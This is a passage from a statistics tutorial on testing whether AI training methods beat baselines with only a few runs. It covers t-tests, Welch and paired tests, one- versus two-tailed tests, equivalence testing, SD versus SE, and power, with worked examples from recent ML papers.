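| Parameters | GuardReasoner | REALGUARD, mean (SD) | Gain | $t$ | p | Holm-corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 81.67 | 82.88 (0.17) | 1.21 | 12.63 | 0.0062 | 0.0123 |
| 3 billion | 82.52 | 84.28 (0.20) | 1.76 | 15.58 | 0.0041 | 0.0123 |
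| 8 billion | 83.95 | 84.91 (0.12) | 0.96 | 14.12 | 0.0050 | 0.0123 |

Doubling the formula for three runs reproduces the uncorrected p-values. Calculating $t$ from the printed means and SDs gives slightly different values, such as 12.3 instead of 12.63, because of rounding.

The team applied Holm's correction because three tests give three chances of a false positive. The correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one. If a corrected value is lower than the one before it, the earlier value replaces it. Here the products are 0.0123, 0.0100 and 0.0062, so all three corrected p-values are 0.0123.

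Liu and colleagues state that the test assumes independent, normally distributed scores and a fixed reference. The fixed reference considerably limits the claim. Each REALGUARD model started from the GuardReasoner checkpoint of the same size, so the test shows that further training with this method improves that checkpoint, but not what would happen if someone also retrained GuardReasoner.

The high values of $t$ also depend on very small SDs, each estimated from three numbers. For the largest model, the SD of the average is 0.12 points, below the SDs for the separate tasks (0.71, 0.17 and 0.33). Gains on one task may have offset losses on another, or the three averages may be close together by chance. The same t-test on each task, using the printed figures, gives two-tailed p-values of about 0.05, 0.06 and 0.08. All nine runs beat their reference, so the direction of the result is more certain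 than the precision implied by a $t$ of 14.

### A retrained baseline with separate scores

Suppose the team in the invented example also retrains the baseline with three seeds and compares the new models with the original baseline checkpoint, as it did with the tested models. The retrained baselines score 46%, 50% and 54%, with a mean of 50% and an SD of 4 points. The tested models scored 54%, 57% and 60% against the same checkpoint.

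Welch's test compares two such groups without assuming that their SDs are equal. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, recommend it for this reason, since two training methods rarely vary by the same amount. With means $\bar a$ and $\bar b$, standard deviations $s_a$ and $s_b$, and $n_a$ and $n_b$ runs, the statistic and its approximate degrees of freedom are

$$t = \frac{\bar a - \bar b}{\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2}{n_a} + \frac{s_b^2}{n_b}}}, \qquad \nu \approx \frac{\left(\frac{s_a^2}{n_a} + \frac{s_b^2}{n_b}\right)^2}{\frac{(s_a^2/n_a)^2}{n_a - 1} + \frac{(s_b^2/n_b)^2}{n_b - 1}}$$

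In the invented example, the standard error is $\sqrt{9/3 + 16/3} = 2.89$ points, so $t = 7/2.89 = 2.42$ with about 3.7 degrees of freedom. The one-tailed p-value is 0.04, compared with 0.028 against the fixed baseline. Welch's test can also give false positives. In a demonstration with five seeds per algorithm, Colas and colleagues obtained a p-value of 0.031 for two algorithms that in fact performed equally well.

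### Pairing by seed

If a tested run and a baseline run share some random variation, the team can subtract one score from the other in each pair and run a one-sample t-test on the differences. Student did this with ten patients who had each taken two sleeping drugs. The extra sleep had an SD of 1.70 hours with one drug and 1.90 with the other. If the results had been unrelated, the differences would have had an SD of about 2.5 hours. The actual SD was 1.17, probably because patients who responded well to one drug tended to respond well to the other.

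Suppose the retrained baselines score 46%, 50% and 54% with seeds 1, 2 and 3. The differences from the tested models are then 8, 7 and 6 points, with an SD of 1, a $t$ of 12.1 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.003. If seed 1 had scored 54% and seed 3 had scored 46%, the differences would be 0, 7 and 14, with a $t$ of 1.73 and a p-value of 0.11. The six scores are the same in both cases, so the team has to fix the pairing before it sees them.

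Pairing also helps only when the two runs in a pair share a source of random variation. Sellam and colleagues pair two models when both come from the same pretrained checkpoint. Using seed 42 for two very different training methods may create no shared variation, and pairing then only reduces the degrees of freedom. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a paper on describing limb movements in words, pairs runs of a new method with DPO runs that used the same training and data-order seeds. It treats the resulting intervals as supplementary evidence because three runs are too few to check the assumption behind them.

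Paired comparisons can still mislead when the same runs are used to choose a method and to test it. *The Predictive–Optimization Gap in GuanDan Self-Play* (2026), which studies how to train programs to play a Chinese card game, compared two variants with a baseline on five matched seeds. The better variant was ahead of the baseline in three of the five pairs, and its average lead across all five was 0.034. In a preplanned replication with five new seeds, the same variant was behind in every pair, with an average difference of −0.056 (95% interval from −0.083 to −0.030).

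### Nine comparisons between six models

A judge can also compare the tested models directly with the retrained baselines. Three models on each side give nine pairings. If the differences in strength simply carry over, the invented rates are:

| | Baseline seed 1 | Baseline seed 2 | Baseline seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested seed 1 | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| Tested seed 2 | 61% | 57% | 53% |
| Tested seed 3 | 64% | 60% | 56% |

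The mean is again 57%. A t-test that treats the nine rates as independent gives a $t$ of 4.85 with 8 degrees of freedom and a one-tailed p-value of 0.0006. But there are only six trained models, and each appears in three comparisons. The weak baseline from seed 1 raises all three rates in its column, and the strong tested model from seed 3 raises all three in its row. If $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance between tested models, $\sigma_B^2$ the variance between baselines and $\sigma_E^2$ whatever is peculiar to a single pairing, the variance of the mean is

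$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar r) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{3} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{9}$$

Only the last term shrinks as if there were nine data points. In the invented table that term is zero, and the row and column averages have SDs of 3 and 4 points. The standard error is therefore 2.89 points, as in Welch's test, and the p-value is again about 0.04. With real data, the same calculation from row and column averages counts the pairing term twice, which gives slightly too large a standard error.

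A simpler design compares each tested model only with the baseline from the same seed. No model then appears twice, so the one-sample test against 50% can use the three rates on the diagonal (58%, 57% and 56%) directly. This design needs 600 verdicts instead of 1,800, but it leaves only 2 degrees of freedom.

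## One-tailed or two-tailed

In the invented example, the p-value is 0.028 if the team tests only for a rate above 50%, and 0.056 if it tests in both directions. At the usual 5% level, the same three runs are significant only in the one-tailed test.

### Two pairs of hypotheses

Let $\mu$ be the long-run mean of the run-level rates, in percent. A two-tailed test and a one-tailed test for improvement use different pairs of hypotheses:

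$$\text{two-tailed:}\quad H_0: \mu = 50, \quad H_1: \mu \neq 50$$

$$\text{one-tailed:}\quad H_0: \mu \le 50, \quad H_1: \mu > 50$$

The one-tailed null hypothesis also covers every mean below 50%. Researchers still calculate the p-value at exactly 50%, because of all the means the null hypothesis allows, 50% is the most likely to produce a high $t$.

Because the t-distribution is symmetric, the two-tailed p-value is twice the one-tailed value when the result is in the predicted direction. When it is in the opposite direction, the one-tailed p-value is 1 minus half the two-tailed value. If the team had predicted a rate below 50%, the one-tailed p-value for its three runs would be 0.972.

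With three runs and the example's standard error, the one-tailed threshold of 2.92 corresponds to a mean of 55.1%, and the two-tailed threshold of 4.30 corresponds to a mean of 57.5%. The observed mean of 57% is therefore significant in a one-tailed test but not in a two-tailed test.

Some authors halve the significance threshold instead of doubling the p-value. Colas and colleagues do this in their tutorial, where a two-tailed result is significant if the area in one tail is below 0.025. Both conventions lead to the same conclusion, but a reader who finds "p = 0.028" in a paper has to know which one it follows to tell whether the result is significant.

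Rejecting $\mu = 50$ shows only that the mean differs from 50%, but researchers nearly always also state the direction. Leventhal (1999), in *Updating the Debate on One- versus Two-Tailed Tests*, points out that the traditional two-tailed test does not provide for a conclusion about direction. He recommends a directional two-tailed test, which allows a conclusion in either direction. With equal tails, it amounts to two one-tailed tests, each at the 2.5% level.

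### Choosing the direction after seeing the data

Suppose a team trains three models, sees that the mean is above 50% and then runs a one-tailed test for improvement. If the mean had been below 50%, the team would have tested for a decline. The team therefore reports a difference whenever $t$ is above 2.92 or below −2.92. If the true mean is 50%, each happens 5% of the time and they can't happen together, so the false positive rate is 10%.

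The same thing happens when a paper compares many models with a baseline and uses separate one-tailed tests at the 5% level to mark rates "significantly above 50%" and "significantly below 50%". Among 100 models exactly as good as the baseline, it will mark about ten on average. A handout for AFNI, a software package for analysing brain scans, warns that a pair of one-tailed tests has the false positive rate of one two-tailed test at twice the level. *That's not a two-sided test! It's two one-sided tests!* (Rubin, 2022) explains how researchers can run such a pair and report it as a two-sided test.

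The team would still falsely claim an improvement only 5% of the time, whatever it would have done with a low mean. That may be enough for someone who will only ever act on claims of improvement. But most readers of a table want to know how often the test produces a false mark in either direction, and that rate is 10%. Testing each direction at 2.5% reduces it to 5%.

### Arguments for one-tailed tests

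A team that fixed its prediction before training can use a one-tailed test without raising the false positive rate. Hales (2024), in *One-tailed tests*, is surprised that psychologists use these tests so little, since they are also more powerful when the researcher has predicted the right direction. He limits his argument to clearly preregistered tests, for which researchers publicly recorded their plan before the study.

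One-tailed tests also fit the way researchers usually state their hypotheses. In *Determining the power of a 1-sided z-test*, Liang, Preacher and colleagues (2025) cite reviews of more than 490 published analyses, in which over 90% of some 2,700 hypotheses predicted a direction. They see little sense in reserving half of the false positive rate for a result that the theory rules out.

They add a second condition, that a result in the other direction would matter little for theory or practice. For example, a regulator will refuse a new sleeping pill whether it is worse than a placebo or merely no better. Similarly, a company that will replace its current model only if the new one wins will keep the current model whether the new one loses or ties.

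In large samples the gain in power is moderate. Lakens (2016), in *Don’t like one-sided tests?*, puts it at 20% in efficiency, which agrees with the standard calculation: for 80% power at the 5% level, a one-tailed test needs about 21% fewer observations. Liang and colleagues give a formula for converting the power of a two-tailed test, $\pi_2$, into that of a one-tailed test, $\pi_1$:

$$\pi_1 \approx \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\alpha/2) + \Phi^{-1}(\pi_2)\big)$$

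Here $\alpha$ is the significance level, $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard normal curve below a value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. At the 5% level, switching from a two-tailed test to a one-tailed test in the direction of the effect raises a power of 69% to 79%.

The formula applies to tests based on the normal curve. With three runs, switching from a two-tailed to a one-tailed t-test increases power by much more than the formula predicts. If the true mean is 57% and the true SD is 3 points, a two-tailed t-test on three runs detects the difference from chance 57% of the time. A one-tailed test detects it 81% of the time, compared with the 69% the formula predicts. A fourth training run would raise the two-tailed test's power to 86%, so a team that can add one doesn't need the one-tailed test.

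### Arguments against

The main drawback of a one-tailed test for improvement is that it can't detect harm. Suppose the invented method had produced rates of 38%, 40% and 42%. A two-tailed test gives a p-value of 0.013, low enough to report that the training made the model worse. A one-tailed test for improvement gives 0.993, so the team can only report that it found no improvement.

Rice and Gaines (1994), in *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, call this an inherent dilemma and name it as one reason ecologists rarely use one-tailed tests. Ruxton and Neuhäuser (2010), in *When should we use one-tailed hypothesis testing?*, require authors to explain in the published paper why they are more interested in one direction, so that readers can judge the explanation. Authors must also explain there why they would treat a large difference in the unexpected direction no differently from a non-significant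 difference in the expected one.

Few alignment papers could meet the second requirement. If researchers train a model to be more honest and the judge then prefers the baseline's answers 60% of the time, they will want to find out why, and other teams will want to know about the result before they try the method. A paper that evaluates a training method therefore needs to distinguish "no better" from "worse", even though the company in the earlier example can ignore that difference when it decides on a release.

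Readers also can't check when the authors chose the direction unless the authors preregistered it. East Carolina University's *One-Tailed NHST*, a teaching note for psychologists, adds that readers are likely to be most suspicious when the p-value is below 0.05 in a one-tailed test but above it in a two-tailed test. The invented example is such a case. Often readers can't even tell which test the authors ran. According to *One- versus two-tailed hypothesis tests in contemporary educational research*, articles in education and psychology journals rarely report it.

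Lakens describes a more radical position, which he attributes to Hurlbert and Lombardi among others. They reject fixed error rates and treat the p-value as a graded measure of evidence, so 0.03 is some evidence, 0.00001 is strong evidence, and it hardly matters whether a result falls just above or below 0.05. This avoids the argument about thresholds, but a reader still needs to know whether a reported p-value is one-tailed or two-tailed.

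### Halving or splitting the level

The same dispute has arisen over drug trials. *One-Sided or Two-Sided ρ-Values (1991)* concludes that one-sided p-values are appropriate in trials meant to confirm that a drug works. The international guideline ICH E9, published in the Federal Register (1998), permits one-sided tests but says researchers should justify them in advance. Regulators prefer that these tests use half the usual two-sided level, 2.5% instead of 5%, which removes their advantage over two-sided tests.

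Under this rule, a one-tailed test for improvement has the same threshold as the upper half of a two-tailed test, which is 4.30 for three runs. Choosing a direction late therefore can't make a nonsignificant result significant. In the invented example, the p-value of 0.028 is above 0.025, so the result isn't significant whichever test the team chooses.

A team that cares mainly about improvement but still wants to detect harm can also divide the 5% unequally between the tails. Lakens recommends this to people who dislike one-sided tests, and Leventhal notes that it can give almost the same power as a one-sided test. The table shows how a split of 4% for improvement and 1% for decline compares for three runs. The second column assumes a standard error of 1.73 points, and the power figures assume a true mean of 57% and a true SD of 3 points.

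| Test | Threshold for $t$ | Mean needed to show improvement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tailed, 5% | 2.92 | 55.1% | 81% |
| 4% above, 1% below | 3.32 or −6.96 | 55.7% | 74% |
| Two-tailed, 5% | ±4.30 | 57.5% | 57% |
| One-tailed, 2.5% | 4.30 | 57.5% | 57% |

The invented example would reach significance with the unequal split, but only if the team had fixed the split beforehand, because choosing it after seeing the result is another way of moving the threshold.

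### Bets on winning a debate

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) used a one-tailed test against 50% to study overconfidence. Pairs drawn from ten language models held 60 debates on six policy motions. After its opening speech, each model privately bet between 0 and 100 on its own chance of winning. Only one side can win, so accurate estimates should average 50%. The 120 opening bets averaged 72.92% with an SD of 7.93 points, which gives a $t$ of 31.67 and a one-tailed p-value below 0.0001.

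With a $t$ this large, the choice of tail makes no difference. Whether the 120 bets are independent matters more. The two models in a debate wrote their opening speeches at the same time and couldn't see each other's bets, so neither could react to the other, but they argued the same motion. A motion that seems easy to argue from both sides could raise both bets and make the calculated standard error too small, while a motion that favours one side could raise one bet and lower the other, making the standard error too large. The language models that judged the debates gave 71.7% of them to the side opposing the motion, although Prasad and Nguyen don't trust these verdicts.

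The bets also depend on each other because each model placed between 11 and 13 of them, and some models were consistently more confident than others. A stricter test uses one average per model. The ten averages range from 65.42% to 79.09%, with a mean of 73.0% and an SD of 4.9 points. The standard error rises from 0.72 to 1.56 points and $t$ falls from 31.67 to 14.8, with 9 degrees of freedom. The p-value is still far below one in a million, so the finding of overconfidence holds without treating the 120 bets as independent. This test still leaves out the variation between motions, and six motions are a small sample of possible debates.

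The tests on individual models show what a one-tailed test can miss. In two further versions of the experiment, models debated copies of themselves. In one, the prompt told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in the other they could see each other's bets. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash bet an average of only 36.25% and 34.58%. Prasad and Nguyen tested only for overconfidence, so the p-values are 0.953 and 0.969, and their results table lists both simply as not significant. (Its caption also states the null hypothesis backwards, as a mean of at least 50%.)

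A one-tailed test for underconfidence would give p-values of about 0.047 and 0.031, so someone who switched direction after seeing these averages could report two significant results. A two-tailed test, which allows for both directions from the start, gives about 0.095 and 0.063, so neither average differs significantly from 50%.

### Showing that a rate is close to 50%

None of these tests can show that two models are equally good. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, explain that a large p-value can come from a precise estimate of a tiny difference or from a noisy estimate of a large one. For example, three hypothetical runs with rates of 49%, 50% and 51% have a mean of 50%, as do three with rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, so each set gives a $t$ of 0 and a two-tailed p-value of 1. The first set suggests that the method makes little difference,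 while the second is compatible with a large gain or a large loss.

To show that a rate is close to chance, a team first has to decide how close is close enough. The Federal Register guideline for drug trials defines the equivalence margin as the largest clinically acceptable difference and requires researchers to state it in the trial's protocol. For a preference rate, the margin could be the largest departure from 50% that wouldn't affect anyone's choice between the two models.

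With a margin of 5 points, the team then runs two one-tailed tests. One tests whether the mean is above 45% and the other whether it is below 55%. For rates of 49%, 50% and 51%, the SD is 1 point and the standard error is 0.577 points:

$$t_{\text{lower}} = \frac{50 - 45}{0.577} = 8.66, \qquad t_{\text{upper}} = \frac{55 - 50}{0.577} = 8.66$$

Each test has a p-value of about 0.007, so the team can conclude that the long-run mean lies between 45% and 55%. For the rates of 40%, 50% and 60%, each $t$ is 0.87 and each p-value is 0.24, so the team can't conclude that the mean lies in that range.

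Each of the two one-tailed tests for equivalence can use the full 5% level, because a claim of equivalence needs both to succeed. If the true mean is 55% or more, the claim is false, and the test against 55% will wrongly succeed at most 5% of the time. Using two one-tailed tests at that level to mark rates above or below 50% doubles the false positive rate, because a rate is marked if either test is significant.

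Three runs rarely give enough precision for this. Even if the mean is exactly 50%, an SD of 3 points, as in the main invented example, gives a $t$ of 2.89 for each test, just short of the required 2.92. The team would need a smaller SD, a wider margin or more runs.

Isager and Fitzgerald recommend also testing whether the effect lies outside the margin, at the 2.5% level in each direction. In the main invented example, the mean of 57% is 2 points above the upper limit of 55%. This gives a $t$ of 1.15 and a one-tailed p-value of 0.18, so the team can't claim that the true rate exceeds 55%. It can't claim equivalence either, because the mean lies outside the margin, and the result is therefore inconclusive.

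Prasad and Nguyen make a claim that calls for an equivalence test. When the prompt told models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their opening bets averaged 50.00%, which the paper describes as precise calibration. With an illustrative margin of 5 points and one average per model, each of the two one-sided tests gives a $t$ of 2.54 and a p-value of about 0.016, so the mean across models passes. But individual models' averages range from 36.25% to 57.08%, with underconfident models canceling out overconfident ones. The result therefore supports a claim about the group's mean bet, not about each model's calibration.

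Equivalence tests also need a more careful experiment than tests for a difference. According to the ICH E9 guideline, many flaws in a trial push its result towards equivalence. A judge that often picks at random or calls too many ties has the same effect, so two models that differ can pass an equivalence test.

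## What to print after the plus-minus sign

Many papers don't report a p-value. They print a mean and a second number after a plus-minus sign, and readers judge from that number whether the rate is reliably above 50%. For the three invented runs (54%, 57% and 60%), a team could print any of these:

| Printed result | Number beside the mean | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 57 ± 3 | SD | How far does a single training run typically land from the mean? |
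| 57 ± 1.7 | SE | How far does the mean of three runs typically land from the long-run mean? |
| 57 (49.5 to 64.5) | 95% confidence interval | Which long-run means are compatible with these three runs? |

The interval multiplies the SE by 4.30, the two-tailed threshold for three runs:

$$57 \pm 4.30 \times 1.73 = 57 \pm 7.5$$

Readers can compare only the interval directly with 50%. It barely includes 50%, which agrees with the two-tailed p-value of 0.056. A team that had planned a one-tailed test would instead report a lower limit of $57 - 2.92 \times 1.73 = 51.9$, which agrees with the one-tailed p-value of 0.028.

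The SD is more useful to someone who plans to train one model and wants to know what rate to expect, but 57 ± 3 is a poor forecast. With three normally distributed runs, the range of one SD either side of the mean contains the next run's rate only 52% of the time, because the mean and the SD are both rough estimates. To contain it 95% of the time, the range must extend $4.30 \times \text{SD} \times \sqrt{1 + 1/3}$ either side of the mean, here from 42% to 72%.

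The number after the plus-minus sign is ambiguous unless it is labelled as an SD or an SE. A reader who mistakes the SD in "57 ± 3" for an SE will calculate a one-tailed p-value of 0.07, and one who mistakes the SE in "57 ± 1.7" for an SD will get 0.01. Readers can't rely on convention to tell which is meant. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, notes that clinical articles mostly report SDs and basic science papers mostly report SEs. *High Incorrect Use of the Standard Error of the Mean*, a survey of three cardiovascular journals, found that authors often used the SE to describe their data when they should have used the SD.

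### Two standard errors are too few for three runs

Many readers double the SE to get an approximate 95% interval. In the invented example this gives 53.5% to 60.5%, which seems to exclude 50% comfortably. But the shortcut comes from the normal curve, and with three runs the interval contains the true mean only 82% of the time. A team that claimed a difference whenever this interval excluded 50% would have a false positive rate of 18%.

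| Runs | Mean ± 1 SE contains the true mean | Mean ± 2 SE contains it | SEs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 82% | 4.30 |
| 5 | 63% | 88% | 2.78 |
| 10 | 66% | 92% | 2.26 |
| Very many | 68% | 95% | 1.96 |

*Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* gives the same 58% for three observations and warns that readers may mistake a one-SE error bar for the spread of the data. *Standard errors and confidence intervals in within-subjects designs* applies the two-SE rule only to means of at least ten measurements.

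### How uncertain the SD is

Three runs say little about how much training runs vary. The previous derivation of the t-test used $V = (n-1)\,\text{SD}^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the true SD. With three normally distributed runs, the probability that $V$ exceeds a value $v$ is simply $e^{-v/2}$, so $V$ lies between 0.051 and 7.38 in 95% of samples. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

$$\text{SD}\sqrt{\frac{2}{7.38}} \le \sigma \le \text{SD}\sqrt{\frac{2}{0.051}}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.52 \times \text{SD} \le \sigma \le 6.29 \times \text{SD}$$

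An SD of 3 points is therefore compatible with a true SD anywhere between about 1.6 and 19 points. GraphPad, which makes statistical software, lists the factors for other sample sizes:

| Runs | Factors for the 95% interval | True SD if the sample SD is 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.29 | 1.6 to 19 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.87 | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.83 | 2.1 to 5.5 |
| 25 | 0.78 to 1.39 | 2.3 to 4.2 |
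| 100 | 0.88 to 1.16 | 2.6 to 3.5 |

The sample SD also tends to be too small. Dividing by $n-1$ makes the squared SD correct on average, but taking the square root shrinks large values more than small ones. The average SD is therefore 11% too low with three runs and 6% too low with five. With three runs, the SD is below the true value 63% of the time.

The t-test already allows for error in the estimated SD through its higher thresholds, so nobody should enlarge the SD before calculating $t$. The error becomes a problem when a team uses the SD for something else, such as planning how many runs to do. Colas and colleagues consider a pilot study of five runs per algorithm that underestimates the SD by 40%, an unlucky but ordinary error. The team would then plan 7 runs per algorithm to detect a difference that requires 17.

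### Dividing by n instead of n − 1

Some software divides by $n$ when it computes an SD. NumPy, a widely used Python library, does so by default, while pandas, another Python library, and the statistics language R divide by $n-1$. In the invented example the squared deviations add up to 18:

| Divisor | SD | SE | $t$ | One-tailed p | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n-1 = 2$ | 3.00 | 1.73 | 4.04 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
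| $n = 3$ | 2.45 | 1.41 | 4.95 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ when computing the SD inflates $t$, which can make the two-tailed test wrongly significant. The inflation is 22% with three runs, 12% with five and 5% with ten. Multiplying an SD computed with $n$ by $\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, which is 1.22 for three runs, corrects it.

A reader can occasionally work out the divisor from a table. In *Projected Distillation*, Deshmukh, Bock and colleagues (2026) trained models on minimally corrected versions of their own failed answers and compared the result with other methods. One of those other methods has a mean accuracy of 17.1% on hard tool-use problems, with an SE of 17.1 points over three training seeds. With a divisor of $n$, the SE of three non-negative scores is at most 82% of their mean, so the team must have used $n-1$. With $n-1$, the SE equals the mean only if two of the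 scores are zero, so two of the runs scored zero or very nearly zero and the third scored about 51%. Readers could have seen this directly if the table had listed the three scores.

### Recovering a test from a published table

A mean, an SD and the number of runs are enough for a t-test. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, propose GAPO, a preference training method. For each batch of preference pairs, GAPO briefly shifts the model's weights in the direction that most reduces its average preference for the better answers. The pairs on which the model worsens most then get less weight in training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct three times with GAPO and three times with SimPO, an earlier method that lacks this step.

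AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark they used, measures the preference rate against GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model. Both methods score well below 50%, so the interesting comparison is between the two methods. GAPO's rate is 38.19 ± 0.48 and SimPO's is 33.83 ± 1.40, and the paper states that the second number is a sample SD. Welch's test gives

$$t = \frac{38.19 - 33.83}{\sqrt{\frac{0.48^2}{3} + \frac{1.40^2}{3}}} = \frac{4.36}{0.854} = 5.1$$

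with about 2.5 degrees of freedom and a two-tailed p-value of 0.02. The degrees of freedom are close to the 2 of a single group because nearly all the uncertainty comes from SimPO's three runs. If the paper had printed the same numbers without a label and a reader had taken them for SEs, $t$ would be 2.9 and the p-value 0.08.

For the length-controlled rate, which corrects for the judge's liking for longer answers, the paper also gives the result for each seed:

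| Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean ± SD | Seed 42 (development) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 30.44 | 30.88 | 33.01 | 31.44 ± 1.37 | 32.10 |
| GAPO | 33.89 | 34.34 | 35.30 | 34.51 ± 0.72 | 35.70 |

Welch's test gives a $t$ of 3.4 and a p-value of 0.04. The individual rates also allow a paired test, which the means and SDs alone would not. The gains for the three seeds are 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, which give a $t$ of 7.9 and a p-value of 0.016. The paired test assumes that runs with the same seed share some random variation.

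Cho and colleagues also say that GAPO varies less between runs. Its sample SDs are lower, but three runs per method are too few to establish this. If both methods had the same true SD, their sample SDs would differ by at least the observed factor 43% of the time for the length-controlled rate and 21% of the time for the raw rate.

The team used seed 42 while developing the method and left it out of the mean. This is good practice, because developers keep the settings that score well, and some settings score well only by luck with the seed used. GAPO's result with seed 42 is higher than with any of the three new seeds, while SimPO's is within the range of its results with the new seeds. However, one run per method is weak evidence of bias, and on the raw rate GAPO's lead was slightly smaller with seed 42 (3.9 points) than with the new seeds (4.36). Including seed 42 in the length-controlled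 comparison would lower the p-value from 0.04 to about 0.006. Much of that drop would come from having a fourth run, but the team may have used this run to choose the settings, so it isn't an independent test of them.

### Why overlapping error bars are a poor test

Readers often look at two error bars on a chart and conclude that the methods differ if the bars don't overlap. The correct threshold depends on what the bars show and how many runs lie behind them. Suppose two methods have the same SE, $s$. The SE of the difference between their means is $\sqrt{2}\,s$, because independent errors partly cancel. Bars that extend a distance $h$ either side of each mean just touch when the means are $2h$ apart, so at that point $t = 2h/(\sqrt{2}\,s)$. The two-tailed p-values are:

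| Bars that just touch | Three runs per method | Ten runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| SE | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| SD | 0.07 | 0.0003 |
| 95% interval | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A gap between SE bars can be weak evidence of a difference, and 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. For example, the 95% interval for the raw rate is 37.0% to 39.4% for GAPO and 30.4% to 37.3% for SimPO. These intervals overlap slightly, but Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.02.

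Error bars also don't show how runs are paired. In the earlier invented example with retrained baselines, the two pairings gave p-values of 0.003 and 0.11, but a chart with error bars would look the same for both.

### Evaluation reruns are not training runs

Suppose the team in the invented example had trained only the second model and judged its answers three times, getting rates of 56.5%, 57% and 57.5%. "57 ± 0.5 over three runs" would be arithmetically correct and would give a $t$ of 24, but the SD from repeated judging measures only how much the judge's ratings vary. Biologists make the same mistake when they confuse replicates (new measurements of one sample) with repeats of the experiment. *Replicates and repeats* (Vaux, Fidler and Cumming, 2012) is about this mistake.

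Deshmukh and colleagues report both kinds of variation for the same method, though for accuracy in mathematics instead of a preference rate. They trained one model with three seeds, and for the first of the resulting checkpoints they also generated answers to a 500-problem test three times:

| What the team repeated | Accuracy | SE |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers from the first checkpoint | 74.9% | 0.3 points |
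| Training, with three seeds (74.9%, 31.1%, 68.8%) | 58.3% | 13.7 points |

These results give no evidence that the method helps on this test. The model scored 70.9% before this training. The run in the first row ended 4 points higher, a gain of many times the SE, but the other two training runs ended below 70.9%, one by almost 40 points. Deshmukh and colleagues put the ratio between the two kinds of spread at roughly fifty and warn that claims about a method must be judged against the spread between training seeds. They label their tables accordingly.

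*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) also states that its SD measures the randomness of generation at a fixed checkpoint and excludes variation between training runs. It reports the uncertainty from the choice of test problems separately, by randomly resampling the problems 4,000 times and measuring how much the average changes.

An SD can also overstate the variation between training runs. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) states that some of its SDs come from 21 results pooled over datasets and three seeds. Such an SD includes the difference between easy and hard datasets, so it would be large even if every seed gave identical results. For its standard summaries, the paper averages over the datasets within each seed and then takes the SD of the three averages, which is the SD to use in a t-test across runs.

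## How three or five runs mislead

Suppose a training method has a true preference rate of 55%, and the rates from individual runs have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A team that trains three models has only a 42% chance of detecting that the rate is above 50% with a one-tailed t-test at the 5% level, and a 24% chance with a two-tailed test. The team needs about six runs to reach 80% power with the one-tailed test, or eight with the two-tailed test.

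These figures follow from the earlier formula for $t$. If the method has a true lead of $\Delta$ points over chance, the numerator gains an extra term:

$$t = \frac{Z + \Delta\sqrt{n}/\sigma}{\sqrt{V/(n-1)}}$$

Power therefore depends only on the number of runs and the lead in SDs. The next table gives the smallest observed lead, in SDs, that reaches one-tailed significance, which equals the $t$ threshold divided by $\sqrt n$. The last column gives the power for the invented method above.

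| Runs | Smallest significant lead, in sample SDs | The same in points, if the sample SD is 4 | Power for a true lead of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.46 | 17.9 | 22% |
| 3 | 1.69 | 6.7 | 42% |
| 5 | 0.95 | 3.8 | 74% |
| 10 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 98% |

With three runs and a typical SD, the team needs an observed lead of 6.7 points to reach significance, which is more than the method's true lead of 5. The result can be significant only if the observed lead is too high or the observed SD is too low.

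### Significant results overstate the lead

If papers report mainly significant results, readers see mainly the lucky experiments. These are the average leads that three-run experiments would report after passing a one-tailed test, again with a true SD of 4 points:

| True lead | Power | Average lead among significant results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% | 4.4 points |
| 5 points | 42% | 6.3 points |
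| 10 points | 85% | 10.3 points |

The SD is misleading too. When the true lead is 5 points, the experiments that reach significance have an average SD of only 2.2 points, so the method seems both better and more stable than it is.

*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls the average overstatement the exaggeration ratio. For normally distributed estimates with 80% power, the ratio is only 1.12. It becomes a problem when power falls below 50%, and when power is below 10%, a significant result is also fairly likely to point in the wrong direction. In the invented case with a true lead of 2 points, a two-tailed test has 8% power, and about 6% of its significant results would point in the wrong direction.

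In a survey of 2,972 people, 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for the other parents, a difference of 8 points (p = 0.015). But other research on sex ratios at birth finds differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a survey of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

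The calculation needs a plausible true effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may be inflated. For a preference rate, a team could use the gains that similar training methods achieved in larger experiments. If those gains were typically 2 points, the 7-point lead in the main invented example would probably shrink if the experiment were repeated.

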